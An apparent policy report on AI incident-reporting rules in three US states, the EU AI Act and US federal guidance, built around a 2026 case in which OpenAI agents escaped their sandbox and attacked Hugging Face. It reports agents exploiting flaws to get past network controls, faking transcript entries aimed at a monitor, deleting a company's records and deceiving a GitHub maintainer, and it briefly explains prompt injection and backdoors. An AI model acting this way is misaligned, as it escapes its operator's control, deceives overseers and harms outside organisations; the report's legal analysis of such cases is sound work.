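The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, recurs almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their modification or removal, that "results in death or bodily injury"
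- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and does not happen in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior"

Only the deception clause, the last in the list, can apply when no harm has occurred.

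A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents arguably did the last two in July, but the damage was not on that scale.

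California's legislature deliberately limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this narrowing among the changes to the bill. In a separate part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, the theft of model weights also counts as a critical safety incident if it only damages property. That broader definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't add to what a developer must report.

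The duty to report falls on any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers unreleased models, so it would apply to OpenAI's research prototype if the prototype was large enough. Developers must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" their models, regardless of who ran the test. If a qualifying incident happened at an outside evaluator such as Irregular, the developer would have to report it after finding out, but the evaluator would have no duty to report unless it also trained frontier models.

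### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having enough facts for a reasonable belief |
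| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

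The reports can be short. They give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms must also cover whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The laws do not specifically require the developer to describe the agent's instructions, which safeguards were off or the state of the sandbox. Reports are exempt from public records laws, and the annual summaries contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

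The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

None of the three states requires anyone to warn the organisation whose systems the agent entered. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not mention the victim. Members of the public can also submit reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. The state offices must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

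### Did the attack on Hugging Face qualify?

Nobody was injured in the July attack, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena tested the attack against each part of the clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They found it uncertain whether each part applied and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. OpenAI and METR published much more evidence a month later, which changes some of the analysis.

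**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen information after getting round its restrictions. The agents might instead have been using every available means to solve the task, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide their efforts. METR later found that the agents had faked transcript entries, which is deception in the ordinary sense. But the agents apparently aimed these entries at an automated check that OpenAI's test did not include, so OpenAI could argue that there was no real monitoring to subvert.

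The clause also requires a link between the deception and the subversion, and that link is weak in this case. The agents got through OpenAI's network controls by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deceptive, and the faked entries are not known to have helped them get out. Their attempts from 9 July to get altered software into OpenAI's testing systems may fit the clause better, because they probably depended on the systems accepting the software as genuine.

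**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The attack happened during an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena pointed out that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not set out to elicit an attack on a real company. The narrow instructions that METR described support this reading. Some of the earlier misconduct also happened during training in May, outside any evaluation.

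SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour in question. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the exclusion more broadly in September, writing that the law covers certain incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". If the statute excluded everything that happened in an evaluation, the deception clause could not apply to most of the 2026 incidents, however deceptive the agents had been.

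**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part to satisfy. Autonomous hacking skill makes an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. They also thought that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of the mass harm described in the statute.

The August reports considerably strengthen the argument for increased risk. Hundreds of agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. This is evidence about the agents' skill, their willingness to attack and the difficulty of stopping them. But "increased" implies a comparison, and the statutes do not say what to compare the risk with. A developer that already considered its model capable of dangerous hacking could claim that it had learned nothing new from the attack.

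The August evidence makes it fairly clear that the attack fell outside the exclusion for evaluations. The other two requirements remain open to dispute, though the case that OpenAI had to report is stronger than it was in July. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. If California's 15 days ran from then, a report would have been due by 4 August, about three weeks before the company published its August findings.

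Most of the other incidents fit even less well, because the clause covers only deception of the developer. Mythos 5 invented people to fool a software maintainer on GitHub, not its developer. In Irregular's tests, the internet connection was open by mistake, so the agents did not subvert any control to use it. One agent deleted a real company's records, but these laws do not make that reportable unless it involved deception of the developer, injury or catastrophic harm.

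### The position of California officials

At a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local's account of the hearing gives no reasons. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

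That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the law. An AI company can have many cyber incidents unrelated to its models, such as an employee opening a malicious email. In July, the developer's own models escaped its control and attacked another company, which is much closer to the danger the law describes.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. The office might have reached the same conclusion afterwards, because so much of the clause is disputed, but Mission Local mentions no reassessment. The office's opinion would not settle the matter in court either, because only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. He may not need to prove that OpenAI should have filed a report, because a large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its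 own published safety framework.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because reports are confidential, outsiders could not tell whether developers had filed many or none.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he made the claim, and he supported it only by mentioning "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Those audits might have exposed weak controls before July, but that is a separate matter from whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

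### Developers must know the answer before they report

Under the deception clause, a developer must report an incident only if an agent deceived it and the incident shows increased risk. Arnold and Llerena's most important objection is that a developer often cannot tell whether either condition is met without investigating, so the government receives a report only after somebody has established the facts that the report was supposed to reveal.

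In the July attack, for example, the public learned of the faked entries only in August, from outside researchers with access to the transcripts. Before then, OpenAI could honestly have concluded that it had no evidence of deception and therefore nothing to report. State officials would have had little basis to disagree, since OpenAI had the transcripts.

New York and Illinois reduce this problem slightly by requiring a report once a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" rather than certainty. But that belief must cover every part of the definition, so a company that knows its agent has broken into someone else's servers faces no deadline while it investigates whether the agent was deceptive. If the break-in itself triggered the duty to report, the developer would need to establish only that its agent had entered a system without permission.

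Investigating slowly is also safer for the company, because the reporting period starts only when it has learned enough about an incident. A developer that never examines its transcripts closely may never have to report. The laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but such a developer can make an incomplete statement in good faith.

### The case for a high threshold

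The narrow definition has a reasonable purpose. These laws deal with catastrophic risk, and California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Developers run a very large number of tests, and agents often do things they shouldn't in them, so the Frontier Model Forum's concern about noise also applies to reports sent to a state emergency office. A high threshold also lets a company's security staff deal with an attack instead of reporting minor faults.

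Arnold and Llerena reply that a high threshold makes sense when reports take a lot of work, but these take very little. A company can write down a date and a short description in minutes, so the states could cover many more events without adding much work. They also argue that the public and the government would already know about an incident that killed dozens of people or caused $1 billion in damage. A report is most useful when the government would not otherwise have the information, which favours covering incidents that have not yet caused serious harm.

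They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as hacking, or that expose safety or security failures. Deception or loss of control would be sufficient but not necessary to trigger a report. For less urgent events, they would allow slower or periodic reporting, or a brief notice followed by a fuller account. GovAI also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses.

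The argument about the burden of reporting is convincing for the reports these laws now require, but less so for the detailed reports that Arnold and Llerena also want, which would take weeks of work after a complicated incident. Their suggestion of a brief notice first mostly solves this, provided that only serious cases need the fuller report. "Unexpected" is harder to use in a law, because it depends on what the developer expected. A company whose agents had escaped several times could say that it had expected the next escape, although the public might be more interested in that one than in the first.

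### Models used only inside the company

Agents can cause harm long before their underlying model is released to the public, so the states' rules on internal use are important for sandbox escapes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Similar requirements take effect in New York in 2027 and in Illinois in 2028, along with annual independent audits in Illinois.

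Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer could include an escape that falls short of a critical safety incident, but the laws don't require the summary to list incidents. The laws also don't define "internal use". A company's own hacking test would seem to count, though a developer might argue that testing a model is different from using it.

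Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip assessments or do them less thoroughly if a reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one. The frameworks provide some protection, because a large developer that promises to assess internal use must do so or risk a penalty. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely decides how thorough the assessment will be.

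The summaries may also stay with the office that receives them. New York expressly allows its office to share them with other government bodies, but the California and Illinois provisions on sharing reports mention only critical safety incidents, not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since the federal government would usually handle a threat to national security and might need the information.

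The other main source of information is the transparency report, which a developer must publish only when it makes a new model available to others. Sharing a model with an evaluator for testing does not count. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype behind most of the July attack, so it might never have had to publish a report on that prototype.

### How the definition could change

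In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI said that California should require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the July attack without requiring injury or proof of deception. Developers might also discover incidents sooner, since they would have to look for them. But the quoted proposal doesn't require them to report what they find. It also wouldn't cover Mythos 5's attempt on the GitHub project, which involved no break-in.

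Requiring every developer to report more kinds of incident under California's SB 53 would probably take an amendment by the legislature. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but this is only partly true of its definition of "critical safety incident". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover "critical safety incident". The Office of Emergency Services can adopt rules that let developers comply through an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but each developer would choose whether to use that option.

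New York has more room to act without new legislation. The RAISE Act allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as information after a critical safety incident. The office could try to use this power to require reports of intrusions or near misses, though a developer might argue in court that such a rule exceeds the statutory definition of a critical safety incident.

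## "Serious incidents" under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires developers to report incidents involving their own models. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, without the $1 billion minimum in the US state laws, so the attack on Hugging Face came much closer to qualifying in Europe than in California. OpenAI reported the attack to the European Commission, but legal and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to, mainly because the Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market.

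### The four harms and the duty to report them

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it causes one of four harms, even indirectly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists them:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
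- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained that they are hard to build reporting procedures around. "Serious harm to property", for example, might include servers a company has to rebuild, or it might require physical damage.

Article 55(1)(c) sets out the reporting duty for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national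 authorities. The article's only deadline is "without undue delay".

Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, but Article 55 refers to the provider of a model. A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface or tools, so an agent is a system that contains a model. OpenAI supplied both the model and the system in July, so the distinction would hardly have helped it. The distinction matters more when another organisation runs the agent, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer might then argue that its model was only one component of that organisation's malfunctioning system. The Commission's reporting arrangements for general-purpose models largely avoid this problem by covering any serious incident in which the model was involved.

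### Guidelines, a code and a template

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) introduced draft guidance on a different duty, set out in Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The draft lists early warning as the first aim of reporting, followed by accountability, corrective action and transparency. These aims would suit sandbox escapes too, but Article 73 covers an agent under test only if it is also part of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

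Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the draft assumes a single system causes each incident, and wanted it to recognise harm from several systems interacting. Six months later, about 700 agents shared the work of attacking Hugging Face, which makes their objection look well founded.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more relevant. Companies sign it voluntarily, and the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to show compliance with the Act. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for an initial report, which act legal summarises.

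| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Among the Act's four harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

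The deadlines for critical infrastructure and deaths apply even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, which covers both theft and a model copying out its own weights. Self-exfiltration is the closest the European rules come to naming a sandbox escape, but an agent can escape without copying its weights.

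An initial report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the developer doesn't yet know some of this, it says so. It then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

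The developer must also provide a root cause analysis by the final report, including the inputs the model received and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. For an escape, that should include the agent's instructions and the state of the sandbox, neither of which California's law specifically requires. However, the list does not require the developer to warn the victim. The report must identify the victim, and the developer could recommend that the AI Office pass on a warning, but that would take longer than emailing the victim directly.

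The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. The template helps make reports comparable but doesn't widen the duty to report. The Code's deadlines bind only companies that choose to follow it. Other providers covered by the Act must still report serious incidents, but they can argue about what "undue delay" means.

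The Code also covers near misses, which the Act doesn't mention. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), signatories must take near misses into account when they identify risks, reassess their safety framework, and update the report on a particular model. Incident reports also cover near misses, among the patterns a developer has noticed, but a near miss does not by itself require a report. OpenAI might therefore have had to reconsider its safeguards after the agents took over its package service in June, without having to tell the AI Office what had happened.

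### Was the attack on Hugging Face a serious incident?

Two of the four harms are easy to rule out. Nobody was hurt, and even if a site that hosts AI models counted as critical infrastructure, nothing published suggests that it was irreversibly disrupted.

Harm to property is more plausible. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and copied private repositories. This was arguably serious harm if "property" includes data and computer systems, but there was no harm to property if the term means only physical objects.

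The clause on fundamental rights might also apply, since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. Some of the private user files the agents took may have contained personal data. But the theft doesn't prove that anyone broke an obligation under data protection law.

Either argument could fail, so the Code's separate category for cybersecurity breaches is important. The July attack was a serious cybersecurity breach by any ordinary standard, and OpenAI had promised to report such breaches within five days. A voluntary code cannot legally add a fifth harm to the Act, so the five-day deadline may apply only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms. Still, it would be awkward for a company to sign the Code and then claim that an attack by hundreds of its agents was not serious enough to report.

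Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A case like Gemini's, in which the model guessed a company's password and stopped, could fall outside the definition of a serious incident because it probably caused no serious harm to property and may not have exposed anyone's personal data. The Hugging Face attack caused much more damage than most of the other 2026 incidents, so it is a poor guide to how the definition will apply to milder ones.

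### Does the Act apply to a model that is still being tested?

Even an incident that causes one of the four harms is reportable only if the Act applies to it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters considered it likely that this exclusion put the July attack outside the Act's reporting rules.

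That argument is strong for the research prototype, which was responsible for most of the attack and which OpenAI never intended to release. It is much weaker for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was already released in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. The exclusion covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it should not cover tests of a model that customers could already use.

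OpenAI could reply that the version it was testing, which had reduced refusals, was not the one on sale. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat further development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If that is right, the attack came under the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it, regardless of the sandbox escape. OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting if the prototype had acted alone.

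A Commission official has taken a broader view that would also cover the prototype. In remarks that Punto Informatico printed in Italian, the official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports this more cautiously, as a view that the Act *can* apply, and adds that specialists consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents.

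The official's view has some merit. The exclusion protects testing, and attacking another company's servers was not part of the test OpenAI designed. It would also be odd if a developer had to report an attack by a public model with all its safeguards on, but not the same attack by an unreleased model with some of them turned down.

The wording of the Act is the main obstacle to the official's view that an escape ends the exclusion. The exclusion applies until a model goes on the market or into service. An escape meets neither condition, because the developer has not supplied the model to anyone, so the official has in effect added a third.

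Hardwareluxx notes that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer that meant to keep its agents offline was not running such a trial, even if they reached the internet. The UK institute's tests came closer, since it connected its agents to the internet on purpose, but their assigned targets were still simulated.

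Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The Commission would then examine whether the developer had managed its risks properly, and would not need to show that a particular event was a serious incident. It would still have to explain why the exemptions did not apply.

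Even if the courts accepted the official's test, it would leave gaps. It requires the model to leave the test environment, so it would not cover a takeover of the developer's own systems, such as the one in June. It is unclear whether an agent "leaves" an environment that was connected to the internet by mistake, as in Irregular's tests. The test also requires an effect on the EU market, which the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal presumably did not have. The AI Office could learn as much about the model's behaviour from that case as from an intrusion in Europe.

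Punto Informatico expects that the Commission's interpretation could lead to its first legal battles with the companies. Until a court decides, cautious developers will probably report any serious escape that affects someone in the EU, although developers have a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

### What the companies reported

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before telling the public, according to an official quoted on 31 July in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it must have contacted the Commission within about a day. Anthropic had found its six runs by 24 July and published them on 30 July. If the Code's five days ran from 24 July, they ended on 29 July, and it is unclear whether Anthropic told the Commission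 by then.

These first contacts may not have been formal reports. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes them as voluntary briefings. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Both accounts could be true if a report followed the briefings. The duty in Article 55 already existed in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

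Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI also reported what its agents had done on the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed such a report on 7 September. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's remarks, printed in Spanish in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), may explain the conflict. He said that the Commission was fully aware of "the incident" and had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, but he did not say which incident the report concerned. He seems to have meant the wiki, the subject of his remarks, but he could have been referring to the earlier report on Hugging Face.

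If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it probably went further than the Act required. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, observes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A dormant wiki full of agents' messages also falls well short of serious harm to property. He suggests that OpenAI had reasons to report anyway, since it had just said publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and the Code does not treat reporting an incident as an admission of wrongdoing.

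A third case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report.

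Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, although the article says the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers' account is correct, an attempted exploit that caused no harm seems to be a near miss. Euractiv reasonably suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

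Outsiders have been unable to check any of this because they know about the reports only from spokespeople and the press. Regnier declined to say when OpenAI's report had arrived, so nobody outside the company and the Commission can judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

### The AI Office's requests for information

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico also called it an investigation. This is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

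Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission send these requests to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, the requests are legally binding and normally come before formal compliance proceedings. Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A provider that ignores one, or answers misleadingly, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

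Hardwareluxx adds that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests made by formal decision, and that the public does not know which kind the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference may not matter much here, because providers of general-purpose models cannot decline to answer a simple request. Mondaq describes the difference only for certain AI systems, whose providers can decline.

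| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials say they are in contact with both companies and may follow up more formally |
| 29 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests, including one set on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring |
| By 9 October | German press reports that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks |
| 6 November | The Commission sends both companies further questions about the incidents |
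| Early December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings, but the Commission confirms only the requests |

It is not entirely clear when the Commission first asked about the incidents themselves. dpa-AFX's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) linked the demands to the attacks on 9 October, and Bloomberg also dates the questions to October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, says the AI Office acted because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But when Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the requests in Dublin that month, she listed the same subjects as in August: security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In November she said that "specific questions" about incidents had followed an initial, more general request. The October reports may therefore have been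 partly about the August requests.

The Commission's November questions show how little it had learned from incident reports. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. It therefore asked how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

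Virkkunen told ECO that companies "always" have to report an incident. The Act requires this only for serious incidents, which may be why some cases reached her through the press. Another reason, she said, is that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A lower reporting threshold would address only the first problem.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups make the related criticism that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. With incident reports, the AI Office depends on the developer to notice the event, decide that it was serious and describe it accurately. The Office's binding requests can help with judging seriousness and getting an accurate description, but not with noticing the event.

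According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could be delayed until January. If it opens them, the companies will probably rely on the exclusion for testing. The Commission would then need a fuller legal justification for applying the Act to escaped models than its official's brief remark.

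## The US federal definition of a control incident, October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" by the agent's conduct and whether anyone had told it to act that way. The EU and the three US states define their reportable incidents mainly by the harm that follows. The federal definition is the closest thing to an official category for sandbox escapes, but it is voluntary.

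Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. These organisations include outside evaluators such as Irregular, which the state laws mostly leave out. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents running with reduced safeguards.

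### The parts of the definition

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".

The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They say severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave a common severity score to future work. Until then, they say each organisation should write its own criteria, so two companies could classify the same event differently. Counts of past incidents already vary widely. Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, found that four developers had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and he put the likely total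 above 80. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. Some of this difference comes from undiscovered events, but some would remain even if every transcript were public, because people disagree about which small cases to count.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agent's beliefs are irrelevant, so the definition avoids the question Anthropic had to revisit in September, when it conceded it had been too confident about what Claude believed during its attacks.

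The limits that the agent compromises can be explicit, such as a blocked network connection or a rule in the prompt, or implicit. Operators need implicit limits because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. But a company that doesn't want to report an incident could claim that it never intended an implicit limit. The agencies reduce this problem by recommending that operators give agents clear instructions about the scope of the task and any restrictions.

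These limits are always the operator's, not those of the organisation whose systems the agent enters. In the Medicare case, for example, OpenAI's agent got past Services Australia's security, but that was a control incident only if OpenAI's own limits, written or not, ruled out breaking into the portal. They surely did, but the wording favours an operator that imposes few limits and writes none down.

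The definition also covers acts that undermine human oversight, so an agent can cause a control incident without leaving its sandbox, for example by interfering with a monitor or passing hidden messages to other agents. California's law covers deception of the developer only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition the federal definition does not have.

The agencies also say that a control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and that it need not affect anyone outside. It therefore doesn't matter whether the Medicare task was training or a test.

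NSA (2026) described the category more loosely in a press release four days later, as "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Unlike the joint definition, this seems to require an effect in the real world, which could exclude an agent that only tampered with a monitor. It also depends on what the user intended rather than on who instructed the agent, so it would include actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. The joint definition is the better guide because all three agencies worked it out in detail, but a company that wanted a narrower or broader reading could now quote the NSA.

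### Source and target

The agencies classify an event as a cybersecurity incident when a system or information is the target, and as a control incident when an AI system is the source. One event can be both. The July attack was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI, while the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster was both for OpenAI.

Federal work on AI incidents had concentrated on AI as a target. SecurityWeek reported that participants in a 2024 CISA exercise dealt with incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems it enabled or created, or the information stored on them. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, slides for a NIST workshop in May, Nelson (2026) listed several roles that AI might play in an incident. Only "victim or target" matched the working definition NIST shared with CISA.

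The agencies say that the two categories overlap but are not identical. Their examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain include agents that move physical machinery without permission, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments. They also include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error. This is an odd example to place outside the cyber domain, because agents did this in Irregular's tests and broke into real companies as a result.

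The two categories probably overlap more than these examples suggest. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of security policies, so an agent that breaks its operator's written rules may cause both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident, even if it affects nobody else. In such cases, the main effect of the new category is that reports cover why the agent acted as well as what it reached.

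### Why the definition excludes prompt injection and backdoors

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model. The agencies treat actions resulting from either as instructed, because a person directed the agent to take them, even though its operator did not.

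The exclusion makes sense for investigators. After a prompt injection, they need to find the attacker and warn others about the hidden text. After an uninstructed attack, there is no outsider to find, so they need to examine the model's behaviour, the task and the sandbox. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

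The exclusion is also limited, because the agencies say only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. If an attacker used a hidden instruction to make an agent copy one file, and the agent then broke into another company's server without being told to, the break-in could still count. However, investigators might have trouble deciding where the attacker's influence ended.

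### Three cases under the definition

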